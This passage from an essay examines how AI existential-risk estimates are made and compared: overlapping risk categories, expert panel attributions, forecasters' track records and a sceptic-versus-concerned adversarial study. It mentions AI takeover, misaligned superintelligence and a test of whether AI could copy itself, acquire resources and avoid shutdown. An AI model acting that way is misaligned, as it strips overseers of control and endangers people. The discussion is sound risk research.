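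The risk questions don't mention uploads either. Respondents might disagree about whether a takeover by an upload counts as a result of "future AI advances", but probably very few considered it at all. The surveys therefore provide almost no evidence about how likely such a takeover is.

### Why overlapping categories matter

Bostrom's direct method for estimating humanity's chances is to give each failure mode a probability, add these up and subtract the total from one. He did not publish such a sum, and he also relied on more general arguments that don't depend on the details of any technology, so nobody can derive a figure for AI from his 25%.

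The direct method works only if no disaster belongs to two categories. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that involves misuse is 6%, and the chance of one that involves misalignment is also 6%. Some catastrophes could involve both, such as a coup in which a dictator's AI helps him take power and then turns on him. If the chance of a mixed catastrophe is 2%, then:

P(misuse or misalignment) = 6% + 6% − 2% = 10%

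Adding the two figures gives 12%, which is too high because it counts the mixed catastrophes twice. The correct total, 10%, can also be found by adding three categories that don't overlap: 4% for misuse alone, 4% for misalignment alone and 2% for both.

The error can get much worse with more categories. If each of the nineteen specific risks on Bostrom's list had a 6% chance, the chances would add up to 114%, which is impossible. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 69%. But AI risks are unlikely to be independent. For example, a race between AI companies could make both misuse and misalignment more likely by leaving less time for security and testing. Two 6% risks linked in this way could coincide more often than the 0.36% of the time expected if they were independent.

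Bostrom's list makes this mistake easy because it includes a superintelligence with faulty goals twice. Anyone who estimates probabilities for both entries has to restrict the shriek to takeovers that leave some form of posthumanity in existence, or they will double-count the cases in which everyone dies.

Overlap also makes it harder to work out how much a safeguard would achieve. A measure that prevented all misuse would cut the total risk from 10% to 4% if every mixed catastrophe needs both causes, but only to 6% if misalignment would have caused the mixed catastrophes anyway. Two people could therefore agree on all the original probabilities and still disagree about how much the measure would reduce the risk.

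The 2026 panel faced a similar problem in deciding which catastrophes to attribute to AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

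Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right. If a terrorist asked a chatbot for help with one step in making a virus, the first group might call the resulting pandemic an AI catastrophe and the second might not. The AI share therefore reflects both what people count as an AI catastrophe and how dangerous they think AI is.

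### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most people's forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

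The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. An AI did so in July 2025. This is a reason to give less weight to their 0.38% estimate for extinction, at least if they thought extinction was unlikely because they expected AI to improve slowly.

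Some forecasts instead predicted faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

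Forecasters who misjudged what AI would be able to do were often right about its effects. According to Todd, most of them expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. To predict extinction, a forecaster has to know even more besides what AI will be able to do, including what goals the systems will have, whether people will respond to warnings and whether anyone could survive a takeover. Someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may have either overestimated or underestimated how hard AI is to align.

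Faster progress does affect the risk, though. The experts on the 2026 panel thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Forecasters on both sides of the argument said rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Anyone who accepts these forecasts and has come to think rapid progress is more likely should also raise their estimate of the risk.

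Forecasters lack feedback on their estimates of extinction risk. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 1%, and you initially think each is equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here after ten years, you should raise your confidence in the second person only from 50% to about 52%, because both expected humanity to survive. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Extinction is also among the least traditional forecasting questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones.

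Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger's estimate because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Gold is right that the number suggests more precision than Hubinger could have. But governments have to guess at the risk even without a number, since, as AI Impacts points out, deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it already depends on a guess about how dangerous it is. AI Impacts also argues that even rough answers are useful, because they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

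### Why sceptics and worried experts did not persuade each other

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study of why people's estimates are so far apart. The researchers brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After long discussions, neither group had moved much towards the other.

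The researchers found some evidence that the disagreement was not just a misunderstanding between the two sides. They also asked the participants to find questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

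Different expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. The sceptics generally expected powerful AI to arrive later and people to have more time to adjust. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included major declines in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the two groups gave similar median forecasts of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Many of the sceptics therefore doubted that AI would cause such a severe catastrophe so soon, rather than believing that it was safe.
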